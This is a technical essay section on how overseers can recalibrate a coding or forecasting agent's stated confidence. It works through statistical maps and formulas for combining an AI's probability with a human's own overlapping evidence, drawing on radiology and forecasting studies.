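Here logit means the log odds. The intercept a moves all the reports up or down, and the slope b stretches or compresses the differences between them. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beta calibration*, show which assumption makes this formula exactly right. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves with the same variance, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is a straight line in the score. The model by Lindley and colleagues makes the same assumption about reported log odds, with means m₁ and m₀ and variance v, and it gives

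b = (m₁ − m₀)/v

a = prior log odds − b × (m₁ + m₀)/2

Platt scaling estimates a and b from past outcomes, so the overseer doesn't have to guess the means and the variance.

Some software applies the formula to the raw report instead of its log odds. Kull and colleagues point out that this version has no setting that leaves every report unchanged, so it can distort the reports of an agent that was already calibrated. With log odds, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 leave every report unchanged.

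### The coding agent's reports after correction

The same assumption lets an overseer work out what a report is worth from the AUROC. Take one working patch and one failing patch at random. The difference between their reported log odds has mean m₁ − m₀ and variance 2v, so the chance that the working patch has the higher report is

AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where d = (m₁ − m₀)/√v

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, and d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. Kaddour and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews of finished patches, which gives a d of 0.286, so the two bell curves overlap almost completely.

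A report z standard deviations above the midpoint between the two means has a likelihood ratio of exp(d × z). At one standard deviation above, the ratio is 1.33, and multiplying the prior odds of 0.54 by it gives 0.72, a probability of 42%. The table uses the midpoint (log odds of 1.05) and variance (1) from the earlier example.

| Agent's report | Distance from the midpoint | Likelihood ratio | Corrected probability |
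|---|---|---|---|
| 28% | 2 standard deviations below | 0.56 | 23% |
| 51% | 1 standard deviation below | 0.75 | 29% |
| 74% | at the midpoint | 1.00 | 35% |
| 89% | 1 standard deviation above | 1.33 | 42% |
| 95% | 2 standard deviations above | 1.77 | 49% |

About two thirds of the patches would get a corrected probability between 29% and 42%. Even a report of 99% would be corrected to only 60%. An overseer who requires a corrected probability of 75% to merge a patch would need a report six standard deviations above the midpoint, which would almost never occur.

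These figures are no more certain than the AUROC, whose 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.70. At the lower end, a report one standard deviation above the midpoint is slight evidence of failure and lowers the probability of success from 35% to 32%. At the upper end, the same report raises it from 35% to 53%.

The AUROC would have to be about 0.92 for 80% to be the right corrected probability for the 89% report, and no choice of map can raise it to that level. Shen proves that a strictly increasing map leaves the AUROC unchanged, along with the error rate an overseer can get by accepting any given share of the answers. Such a map changes the reported numbers but keeps them in the same order, so the top 100 patches before correction are still the top 100 afterwards.

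### Low calibration error with little information

Kaddour and colleagues cut GPT-5.2-Codex's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 with Platt scaling, but a low calibration error doesn't make the corrected numbers informative. Always reporting the base rate also gives perfect calibration, and the corrected numbers in the table are close to constant. If the bell-curve model is right, their calibration error is zero and their Brier score is 0.223, slightly better than the 0.228 from always reporting 35%.

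A test on stock-market forecasts had a similar result. Zając and Dyrek (2026), in *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?*, used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for a yes-or-no question instead of writing text. For each of 87 Fridays it read the week's headlines and gave the chance that the Nasdaq-100 share index would be lower four weeks later. Its average forecast was 48%, and the index fell in about 38% of cases. Zając and Dyrek corrected the forecasts by a shift to the base rate:

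logit p = logit r − (mean logit of the reports so far) + logit(base rate)

The base rate came from the index's history since 1990, so the correction needed almost no outcomes from the test period. It reduced calibration error from 0.101 to 0.015. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.51, no better than chance, and the Brier score was 0.236, compared with 0.235 for a forecaster who always gave the historical frequency.

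The correction was still worth a lot to someone acting on the forecasts. A simulated investor who used Jev's raw forecasts to decide how much to hold in shares stayed almost entirely out of a rising market and earned 3.1% a year. With the corrected forecasts, the investor earned 14.5%, compared with 15.3% from holding the index fund throughout. The corrected forecasts led the investor to keep 98% in the fund on average, so nearly all the gain came from ignoring the misleading raw forecasts.

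To improve discrimination, an overseer has to use more of the record than the reported numbers. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) estimates an agent's chance of success from a bank of past experience. On the software repairs in SWE-bench Verified, its estimates had an AUROC between 0.775 and 0.846 for four models, and discrimination improved as the bank grew. Kaddour and colleagues used different repairs, so the gap from their 0.58 is only a rough guide to the benefit. At an AUROC of 0.80, an estimate one standard deviation above the midpoint would raise a prior 35% chance of success to 64%, and an estimate two standard deviations above would raise it to 85%, so an overseer could merge some patches on estimates like these.

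### Choosing a map

The shift to the base rate is Platt scaling with the slope fixed at 1. It suits an overseer who knows the base rate well and has few logged reports with outcomes. In the market study, Platt scaling and isotonic regression had only 26 to 87 past outcomes to fit, and both produced worse forecasts than the historical frequency did. The windows also overlapped, so the test period held only about 22 independent outcomes.

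Because the shift doesn't change the spread of the reports, it works badly for an agent whose numbers vary a lot for no good reason. Jev's forecasts from headlines ranged only from 45% to 54%, so their spread did little harm. In the coding example, the shift turns a report of 95% into 81%, while Platt scaling with the right slope of 0.29 turns it into 49%.

Temperature scaling divides the log odds by a fitted number T and has no intercept, so it can't move a report across 50%. If an agent reports more than 50% on every patch and only 35% of the patches work, its calibration error will be at least 0.15 at any temperature. Shen found eight cases close to this limit among 22 pairings of model and question set. Gemma 3 1B, for example, answered 26% of a set of school science questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.69. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.26, and Platt scaling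 reduced it to 0.03. Temperature scaling is therefore a poor choice for overseeing agents that usually fail.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher report never means a lower chance of success. It sorts the cases by report, computes the success rate at each level, and merges neighbouring levels wherever the rate falls as the report rises. If 8 of 20 patches reported at 85% confidence worked and 6 of 20 reported at 90% did, both levels get 14/40, or 35%. The resulting step function can follow any rising pattern, including some that Platt scaling would miss.

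That freedom is useful, but risky when the record is short. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that isotonic regression often reduced calibration error the most in a test on mathematics questions. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) compared four maps across several models and question sets. It found that Platt scaling was best overall and that isotonic regression was unstable when the calibration set was small. In Khan and Misri's smallest group, which had 25 cases, isotonic regression returned a probability of exactly 0 or 1 every time. An automatic rule would treat those values as certainty, so an overseer who uses isotonic regression should keep its output away from 0 and 1.

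Isotonic regression can also discard detail. With 200 labels for each pairing, the step functions Shen fitted reduced an average of about 20 distinct confidence levels to about five, and in the worst cases to one, which assigns the base rate to every case.

Other maps relax the bell-curve assumption. The three-parameter map by Kull and colleagues treats reports near 0% and near 100% differently. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) shows that if the two bell curves have different variances, the correct map includes the square of the log odds. If an agent's reports vary more on failing patches than on working ones, this map turns downward at the top, so past some point a higher report means the patch is less likely to work. An overseer would need many outcomes for very high reports before trusting that downturn.

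If an agent uses only a few round numbers, the overseer can skip the curve and record a success rate for each number.

A report of exactly 100% has infinite log odds, so the overseer must replace it with something like 99.9% before using Platt scaling. The choice of replacement can change the fitted slope considerably. Khan and Misri had a related problem with probabilities that Laya's log had rounded to zero. The temperature correction for one group ranged from 2.25 to 4.20 depending on the small value they substituted for zero, although the calibration error after correction barely changed.

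### How many outcomes the map needs

The base rate is the easiest thing to estimate. After 100 patches with 35 successes, its 95% interval runs from about 26% to 44%, and after 1,000 patches with 350 successes, it runs from 32% to 38%. Either record shows that an average stated confidence of 73% is far too high.

The slope takes longer. If the reports have a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale, the standard error of b is roughly

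1/√(n × 0.35 × 0.65)

With 100 patches, the slope's standard error is 0.21, so an estimated slope of 0.29 has a 95% interval from about −0.12 to 0.70. The overseer couldn't tell whether higher stated confidence goes with better outcomes, worse outcomes or neither. The overseer would need about 420 patches for an 80% chance of showing that a true slope of 0.29 is above zero. With 1,000 patches, the interval narrows to between 0.16 and 0.42.

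Published experiments often suggest that far fewer labels are enough. Khan and Misri counted how many labels per group each map needed to bring average calibration error below 65% of its original value. A temperature needed 10, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. In a company's test of Jev, a temperature fitted on 50 labels cut calibration error from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels cut it only to 0.058 (Islam, 2026, *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*). Lowering calibration error mostly means correcting the level, so these results don't show that 50 labels are enough to learn how much a high report should raise an overseer's credence.

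Small samples also distort tests of the finished map. Calibration error can't be negative, so chance alone pushes it above zero. Khan and Misri simulated a perfectly calibrated model and found that its measured calibration error could reach about 0.20 with 25 cases but stayed below about 0.05 with 681. An overseer who measures a calibration error of 0.15 on 25 new patches therefore has no evidence that anything is wrong.

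When data are scarce, a common remedy is shrinkage, which pulls an estimate toward a default value, less strongly as outcomes accumulate. Berta and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the log loss that weakens as the number of cases grows. The overseer has to choose the default. Shrinking the slope toward 1 means trusting the spread of the agent's reports until there is evidence against it, and shrinking it toward 0 means relying on the base rate. For an agent with an AUROC of 0.58, a default near 0 is better because the best estimate of the slope is only 0.29.

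### Averages that hide opposite errors

A single map from stated confidence to accuracy can look good on average and still be wrong for every kind of task. Laya's calibration error over all 1,065 cases was 0.073, a figure many users would accept. But its average confidence was 22 points too high on questions with 12 options and 5 points too low on questions with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled. When Khan and Misri fitted one temperature to all the cases, calibration error rose to 0.173 because the two groups needed corrections in opposite directions.

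The errors that had cancelled out caused serious problems when Khan and Misri used the confidence to route work. They set a cut-off above which Laya should have answered alone with a 10% error rate, and they sent the remaining cases to a person.

| Routing rule | Share Laya answered | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|
| One cut-off, raw confidence | 6.9% | 13.0% |
| One cut-off, confidence corrected by group | 46.3% | 10.5% |
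| Separate cut-off for each group, raw confidence | 45.4% | 10.3% |

The last two rows are almost the same because correcting a group's numbers doesn't change their order. Most of the benefit came from separating the groups, which an overseer could do without fitting a curve. The questions were synthetic and other language models had labelled them, so the size of the gain may differ on real support tickets.

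An overseer choosing between models also can't simply send a task to the one with the higher stated confidence. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) applies Platt scaling to each language model separately, which makes their confidence comparable, and then uses the corrected numbers to decide which model's answer to use.

Splitting the record into groups leaves fewer outcomes in each, and errors can still differ within a group. Among Laya's questions with three to five options, confidence was 22 points too low on Japanese texts and 15 points too high on Arabic ones. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) fits a separate Platt map to each cluster of similar code changes, on the grounds that one map for the whole task can't correct errors that vary from sample to sample. If a cluster has only a dozen cases, though, its map will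 mostly reflect chance.

### Sharing a record across task types

Hierarchical maps are a compromise between one map for everything and a separate map for each group. They let each group differ from the average, but only as far as its own outcomes justify. The simplest version corrects a success rate. Say that 2 of 10 patches to a database worked, while the agent's overall rate is 35%. If the overseer treats the overall rate as worth 20 patches, the estimate is

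(2 + 0.35 × 20) / (10 + 20) = 30%

After 20 successes in 100 database patches, the same formula gives 22.5%, much closer to the group's success rate of 20%. The weight of 20 is a judgement about how much task types differ. With enough groups, the overseer can estimate the weight from the record.

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, extends Platt scaling in this way for an AI system that searches the web and forecasts future events:

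logit p = a + b logit r + δₛ

All question sources share the intercept and the slope, and each source s has its own offset δₛ. The offsets were included because the forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a collection of economic statistics. The fitting adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared offsets, so a source with few outcomes stays close to the shared map.

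The gains were small. Murphy scored forecasts on a scale where always answering 50% earns 50 points and perfect forecasts earn 100. In preliminary tests with the model Kimi K2.5, when the system could also see the market's forecast, ordinary Platt scaling added 0.72 points and the hierarchical version added 0.98. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, neither gave a clear gain on 400 questions. A map can't add much to forecasts that are already close to calibrated. The test left out one forecast at a time, so other forecasts on the same question could remain in the data used for fitting. That should have made the maps look better than they are, which makes the lack of a clear gain more convincing.

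Statisticians have used the same idea for human experts. In *Calibrating Expert Assessments Using Hierarchical Gaussian Process Models*, Perälä, Vanhatalo and Chrysafi (2020) worked with six fisheries experts who estimated the size of various fish stocks as a fraction of their size before any fishing. The true fractions were known because the stocks were either simulated or unusually well documented. The experts tended to overestimate depleted stocks and underestimate healthy ones, so adding or subtracting a constant wouldn't have corrected their estimates.

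Perälä and colleagues treat each expert as a faulty measuring device. Using the known stocks, they fit a curve for what the expert tends to report at each true value and estimate how much the reports scatter around it. For a new stock, they use Bayes' rule to infer the likely true value from the reports. The curves also depend on the expert's background, so each expert's curve is based partly on data from similar experts. The corrected estimates were better than both the uncorrected ones and a guess that treated every fraction as equally likely. An overseer could use the same method when an agent estimates a quantity, such as how many hours a repair will take.

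### When the cases change

A map describes the cases that produced it. In the simplest kind of change, successes become rarer or more common but the agent reports on each as before. The likelihoods then stay the same, and the overseer only has to replace the old base rate:

new logit p = old logit p − logit(old base rate) + logit(new base rate)

If the base rate falls from 35% to 20%, a corrected probability of 42% becomes 25%.

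A change in the mix of tasks can look like this but be more complicated. Suppose that half of an agent's patches are one-line repairs, of which 60% work, and half are larger repairs, of which 10% work. The overall success rate is 35%. If larger repairs become 80% of the total, that rate falls to 20%, although the agent's success rate on each kind hasn't changed. The formula gives the right average, but its estimates for individual patches may still be wrong, because the agent may report its confidence differently on the two kinds of repair. If the overseer had kept a separate record for each kind, neither record would have needed correction.

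Evidence from language models suggests that a map fitted to one kind of question often doesn't carry over to another. For Qwen2.5-7B, Shen's best temperature was 0.97 on school science questions, which leaves the reports almost unchanged, and 8.94 on questions designed to attract common misconceptions, which flattens them drastically. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that transfer between datasets and between models is asymmetric, so a map that works in one direction may fail in the other.

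Khan and Misri tested both new and altered material. With a random split of Laya's questions, correcting each group reduced average calibration error from 0.143 to 0.073. When they fitted the correction on six of their seven question sets and applied it to the seventh, the error fell only to 0.099, and the correction made it worse on two of the sets. Random splits put very similar questions in both the fitting and test data, so they overstate how well a correction will do on future work.

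Rewriting the texts in capital letters cut Laya's accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its average calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. A correction map fitted on the original texts still reduced that error to 0.169, and one fitted on the capitalised texts reduced it further, to 0.116.

An overseer can check for such changes by adding up the corrected probabilities for each new batch of patches and comparing the total with the number that worked. If the total for 100 patches is 35 and the map is still accurate, usually between 26 and 44 of them will work. A count of 20 would be a good reason to stop using the map and look at what has changed. The overseer should also run this check separately on each task type and on reports of high confidence, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

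## Combining the number with the overseer's own evidence

A recalibration map shows how often an agent has been right when it stated a particular confidence. It doesn't include what the overseer has learned about the current case. Suppose an overseer reads a patch and gives it a 70% chance of working, while the agent's recalibrated confidence is 80%. Adopting the 80% would ignore the overseer's own reading of the patch, but multiplying the two sets of odds would double-count everything that the overseer and the agent both noticed in the code.

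### What the report adds

Let h stand for everything the overseer knows before the agent reports q. Bayes' rule then gives

P(right | q, h) / P(wrong | q, h) = [P(right | h) / P(wrong | h)] × [P(q | right, h) / P(q | wrong, h)]

The last term compares working and failing patches that looked the same to the overseer, whereas the likelihood ratio in a recalibration map compares all working patches with all failing ones. If the agent's confidence depends only on things the overseer has already seen and weighed, the last term is 1 and the report should not change the overseer's estimate, however well calibrated the report is.

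*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of an AI's signal to a person as how much it reduces expected loss for an ideal reasoner who already has the person's information. This can be much larger or smaller than the signal's value by itself. In the paper's medical example, 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. After one flag, the chance of disease is only 6.5%, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If the doctor and the AI use independent evidence, two flags raise it to 83%. If the AI reads the same X-ray as the doctor and always flags the same patients, two flags leave it at 6.5%. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, so the doctor can't tell from its accuracy score how much to update.

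### A formula for overlapping evidence

A simple model shows how much the overlap matters. Suppose that n sources report on a claim with an even prior, and that each is calibrated and equally informative. Write Lᵢ for the log odds that source i reports. Among true claims, each Lᵢ follows a bell curve with mean m and variance 2m, and among false claims the mean is −m and the variance is the same. (With the variance at twice the mean, the multiplier in the model by Lindley and colleagues is 1, as calibration requires.)

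Let ρ be the correlation between any two reports among claims with the same outcome. Because the sources are interchangeable, their sum S contains all the information in the separate reports. Among true claims,

mean of S = nm

variance of S = n × 2m + n(n − 1) × ρ × 2m = 2mn[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For two bell curves with means M and −M and a shared variance V, the log likelihood ratio at S is 2MS/V. Substituting the mean and variance above gives

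joint log likelihood ratio = S / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The overseer adds up the individual log likelihood ratios, as if the sources were independent, and divides the sum by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. For two sources, the divisor is 1 + ρ.

In the example, the overseer's 70% has log odds of 0.85 and the AI's 80% has log odds of 1.39, for a sum of 2.23.

| Correlation ρ | Sum divided by | Joint log odds | Combined probability |
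|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 2.23 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.72 | 85% |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.40 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.18 | 76% |

With a correlation of 0.6, the overseer ends up at the AI's own 80%, but the overseer's own evidence still affects the result. An overseer who had put the patch at 50% after reading it would end up at 70%. With a correlation above about 0.61, the combined probability falls below 80%, even though the overseer and the AI both think the patch probably works. Two sources with nearly the same evidence should give nearly the same number, so the overseer's lower figure suggests that the AI's 80% is partly noise.

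If the prior isn't even, the overseer should subtract the prior's log odds from each report's log odds, combine the remainders, and add the prior's log odds back once. With a base rate of 35%, the same two reports give 95% if they are independent and 83% if their correlation is 0.6.

Winkler's *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* (1981) presented an early consensus model that allows for dependence between sources. Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) showed that dependent sources are worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. Jacobs's *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* (1995) gave a similar analysis for experts. In the model above, two sources with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 2/1.6, or 1.25, independent sources.

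*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) treats evidence as a collection of separate cues, such as a suspicious line of code or a similar past bug. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's cues that the overseer already has. When the overseer and the AI are equally informative, λ equals the correlation ρ, so a correlation of 0.6 means that the overseer already has three fifths of the AI's cues.

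### When one source is better than the other

A better source doesn't simply get more weight in proportion to its accuracy. Write τ for the strength of a source's evidence, which is the m of the earlier model and grows with the number of cues. Kong and colleagues derive the ideal weights on the person's log odds and the AI's:

weight on the person = (τ_H − λτ_A) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

weight on the AI = τ_H(1 − λ) / (τ_H − λ²τ_A)

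Suppose the AI has twice as much evidence as the overseer, with τ_A = 2 and τ_H = 1. In this model, the overseer alone is right 76% of the time and the AI alone 84% of the time. The overlap can be at most 0.5, because at that level half of the AI's cues already include all of the overseer's.

| Overlap λ | Weight on the overseer's 70% | Weight on the AI's 80% | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|
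| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 80% |

In the last row, the AI knows everything the overseer knows and more, so the overseer should adopt its number. This is DeGroot's condition for deference. When the AI is weaker and has only cues the overseer also has, the weights are 1 for the overseer and 0 for the AI.

Ignoring shared evidence can make an overseer too sure of a combined estimate of a quantity, even when the estimate itself is no worse. Suppose an overseer thinks a repair will take 10 hours and an equally reliable AI estimates 14. With no strong prior, the best combined estimate is 12 hours whether or not they share evidence. But if half the evidence is shared, the two estimates together have only a third more precision (one divided by the variance) than either alone, while an overseer who treated them as independent would think the precision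 had doubled. Amin and colleagues split the AI's estimate into a part that can be predicted from the person's own estimate and an independent remainder.

No fixed rule for combining sources is safe for every degree of overlap between them. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves this for rules that turn two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no decision. Unless such a rule essentially always follows the same source, it will sometimes do worse than the least accurate source. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for someone who understands each source separately but knows nothing about their correlation. With two possible states and two possible actions, the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff uses one source and ignores the rest.

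Both results concern the worst case, and an overseer can often do better by estimating the correlation. From a record of past patches, they can compute the correlation between their own log odds and the agent's, separately for patches that worked and patches that failed. Even a rough range may settle a decision. Correlations between 0.3 and 0.9 give the patch in the example a 76% to 85% chance of working, which settles the decision for an overseer who merges at 75% but not for one who merges at 80%.

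### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The best evidence on how experts combine an AI's probability with their own comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2023). In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays drawn from 324 past cases at Stanford's hospitals. For each case, they estimated the probability that the patient had various conditions and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

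Everyone saw the X-ray. The experiment varied two further pieces of information in a two-by-two design:

| | No clinical history | Clinical history |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | X-ray only | X-ray, doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results |
| AI | X-ray and the AI's probabilities | All of these |

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It had no access to the clinical history, so the radiologists could have information it lacked. Before they started, they read about the AI's performance, learned that it used only the X-ray, and looked at 50 examples of its output.

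Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy against the judgment of five chest specialists from Mount Sinai. The specialists assessed every case using the X-ray and the patient's history, and a condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates exceeded 50%. The main analysis covered two broad findings: airspace opacity (a clouded area of lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

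The AI had an AUROC of 0.85, higher than 78% of the radiologists. Statistically combining the AI's number with a radiologist's unaided one raised the AUROC to 0.88, so the radiologists could both add to the AI's prediction and gain from it. Seeing that prediction reduced the average gap between their probability and the AI's by 18%, but it didn't improve their accuracy on average. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the panel's verdict by 4%.

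The AI's average effect combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Seeing its prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but less accurate when the prediction was in the middle of the range. It also improved the accuracy of radiologists who had been unsure on their own and reduced the accuracy of those who had been confident that the condition was absent.

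To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues used the two parts of the experiment in which the same radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI. They fitted the equation

log odds with AI = b × (log likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × (own log odds without AI)

An ideal reasoner has b = d = 1 and uses the AI's likelihood ratio conditional on what they already know. The estimates were 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. The best-fitting version of the equation used the AI's likelihood ratio as if it were independent of the radiologist's own reading, although both were based on the same image. Versions that allowed for the dependence fitted clearly worse.

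### Why underweighting alone does no harm

Giving too little weight to the AI wastes information, but it cannot explain why radiologists got worse. Suppose a radiologist is at 40% and would treat at 50% or more. If the correct answer after seeing the AI is 70%, someone who applies a quarter of the update ends up at 48% and leaves the decision unchanged. Someone who applies half of it ends up at 55% and changes the decision. In both cases, the new probability lies between the old one and the correct one. If it crosses the threshold, the correct probability must have crossed as well, so every changed decision is one that an ideal reasoner would also have made. (That decision can still turn out badly for a particular patient, but it is the best one given the evidence.)

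This proof assumes that the radiologist gives full weight to their own evidence. The estimated weight of 0.88 is close to that, but any weight below 1 pulls the radiologist's own view towards 50% and can cause mistakes by itself.

Neglecting dependence is more dangerous because it can move a person in the wrong direction. The panel found the two main conditions in about 15% of assessments. Suppose a radiologist has noticed a faint shadow and puts the chance of one of these conditions at 40%, while the AI's prediction, taken alone, indicates a 30% chance. Because 30% is twice the base rate, it would count in favour of the condition if it were independent evidence, and the estimated weights would move the radiologist from 40% to 47%. But the radiologist's 40% already takes the shadow into account. If the AI usually gives more than 30% to images with such a shadow when the condition is present,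 its 30% is evidence against the condition, and the radiologist should move below 40%.

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the assessments by how the correct update compared with the one that ignores dependence, before any underweighting, and measured how the AI changed the radiologists' error:

| Update that ignores dependence | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|
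| Right direction, no larger than the correct update | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Right direction, larger than the correct update | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The average of these changes, weighted by each group's share, is an increase of 0.2 points, which is why the AI seemed to make no difference on average. The model in which radiologists don't neglect dependence predicted an improvement in all three groups, so the increases in error are good evidence that the radiologists were double-counting.

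Giving the AI too little weight can partly offset the mistake of ignoring overlap. Kong and colleagues show that a person who ignores overlap but gives the AI full weight can do worse with a weak AI than alone once the overlap exceeds 0.5. If the person gives the AI only 0.285 of its proper weight, the overlap has to exceed 0.86 before this can happen. Telling reviewers to trust an AI more can therefore make them less accurate, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

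This problem is sometimes minor because the overlap is small. Kong and colleagues estimated the 0.285 from an existing experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with help from GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, two older models. The estimated overlap was 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the workers' accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. They lost accuracy mainly by giving the models' answers too little weight. With GPT-4o's help they were right 85% of the time, while GPT-4o alone was right 88%. The overlap is probably much larger when a doctor and an AI read the same X-ray, or when an overseer and an agent read the same patch.

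### Giving each case to the human or the AI

If people combine the evidence badly, an institution can decide for each case whether a person should review it and, if so, whether that person should see the AI's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues compared three options for each level of the AI's prediction: the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the prediction. They weighted a false positive half as heavily as a false negative, based on the radiologists' own choices, and valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case.

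For airspace opacity, the best policy rarely showed radiologists the AI's prediction. When the AI was confident, it did better alone than a radiologist who saw its prediction, and seeing the prediction saved the radiologist no time. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without the prediction. If a missed diagnosis cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. If it cost so much that the cost of radiologists' time was negligible by comparison, radiologists took part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's prediction. The best policy for ideal reasoners would show them the prediction in far more cases, so the policy for radiologists compensates for their reasoning errors and would change if training corrected them.

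Overseers should not apply the exact split to other work. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a more accurate AI should handle more of the cases. CheXpert also gave only a number, whereas a language model can explain its answer and respond to questions. The experiment gave radiologists no feedback that might have taught them how much to trust the AI. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they knew they were getting only those the AI found difficult, and the calculation doesn't account for this.

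The panel's verdict can also differ from the truth about the patient. When Agarwal and colleagues instead used the other participants' average assessment as the standard, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. When they used only cases on which the panel was clearly decided, it beat 61%. So whether the AI outperformed most radiologists depends on who defines the right answer. The pattern of help and harm is more secure because it held under each of these changes. The conclusion that radiologists double-counted evidence depends on the further assumption that the probabilities they reported capture everything their reading shared with the AI's, and the analysis behind it wasn't preregistered.

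### A weaker model can improve a better forecast

*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake for overseers to ignore an AI that is less accurate than they are. It covers 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd of forecasters or a statistical model. Four open models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family, made their own forecasts without seeing the existing ones or searching the web.

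| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 0.0946 |
| Existing forecast, recalibrated | 0.0757 |
| Existing forecast combined with the four models | 0.0732 |

The best model scored 25% worse than the existing forecast, but adding the models to that forecast improved it by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

Let g be the existing forecast, f the model's and y the outcome. If the overseer moves from g towards f by a fraction w, the expected Brier score is

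E[(g − y)²] + 2w E[(f − g)(g − y)] + w² E[(f − g)²]

This is lowest when

w = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

The weight in this formula depends on whether the model's disagreements with the existing forecast predict that forecast's errors, not on the model's own accuracy. Suppose that whenever a market's forecast is 70% and a model's is 50%, the event happens 66% of the time. The model is off by 16 points and the market by only 4, but the best weight on the model is still (0.20 × 0.04)/0.20² = 0.2, which moves the forecast a fifth of the way from 70% to 50%, to 66%.

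The models received less weight when more people had contributed to the existing forecast. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 for the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation and 0.03 for the quarter with the most. This may be because a large crowd has already used most of the information a model has, but busy and quiet markets may also differ in other ways.

The models' stated confidence did not indicate when they should override the existing forecast. It predicted whether the model's forecast or the existing one would be closer to the outcome with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.50, no better than chance. An estimate based on each model's past record against the same kind of forecast had an AUROC of 0.68.

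Tiwari and colleagues also tested what happens when models see the existing forecast first. The models' forecasts moved closer to it, which improved their Brier score from 0.102 to 0.098 but reduced the most they could add to the existing forecast by 53%.

These gains come from forecasts that the models made after the events, but the questions were dated after the models' training data ended. On a separate set of 1,173 later questions, the improvement was similar in size, but its confidence interval included zero. The four models are also weaker than current commercial ones, so the gain may be a different size with those. The algebra is the same for any model, and it also applies when the overseer's own judgement replaces the market's.

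### Record first, then fit both judgements

An overseer can use a record of both judgements and the outcomes to account for the overlap, the quality of each source and the agent's miscalibration together, without estimating each one separately.

1. Write down a probability before seeing the agent's number or its explanation. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, likewise define a person's confidence as the confidence they have before seeing the AI's.
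2. Ask the agent for its number without revealing the first one.
3. Log both numbers, and add the outcome when it is known.
4. Fit the two numbers to the outcomes together. With h for the overseer's probability and q for the agent's, a suitable formula is

logit P(right) = a + b logit h + c logit q

This is Platt scaling with a second input. If the normal model holds and both sources are calibrated, b and c approach the weights that Kong and colleagues derive, and a approaches the prior log odds times (1 − b − c). For two equal sources with a correlation of 0.6, each weight is 1/1.6, or 0.625. If a source is overconfident, its weight shrinks to compensate.

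Suppose the fit gives a = −0.3, b = 0.6 and c = 0.2. An overseer who puts the chance of success at 70%, and then learns that the agent puts it at 80%, should settle on 62%. If c is close to zero, the agent's number adds almost nothing to the overseer's own estimate, even if it predicts success quite well by itself.

Fitting a separate map to each source and then multiplying their odds would not give the same result, because each map would be right on its own but contain no information about how the sources overlap.

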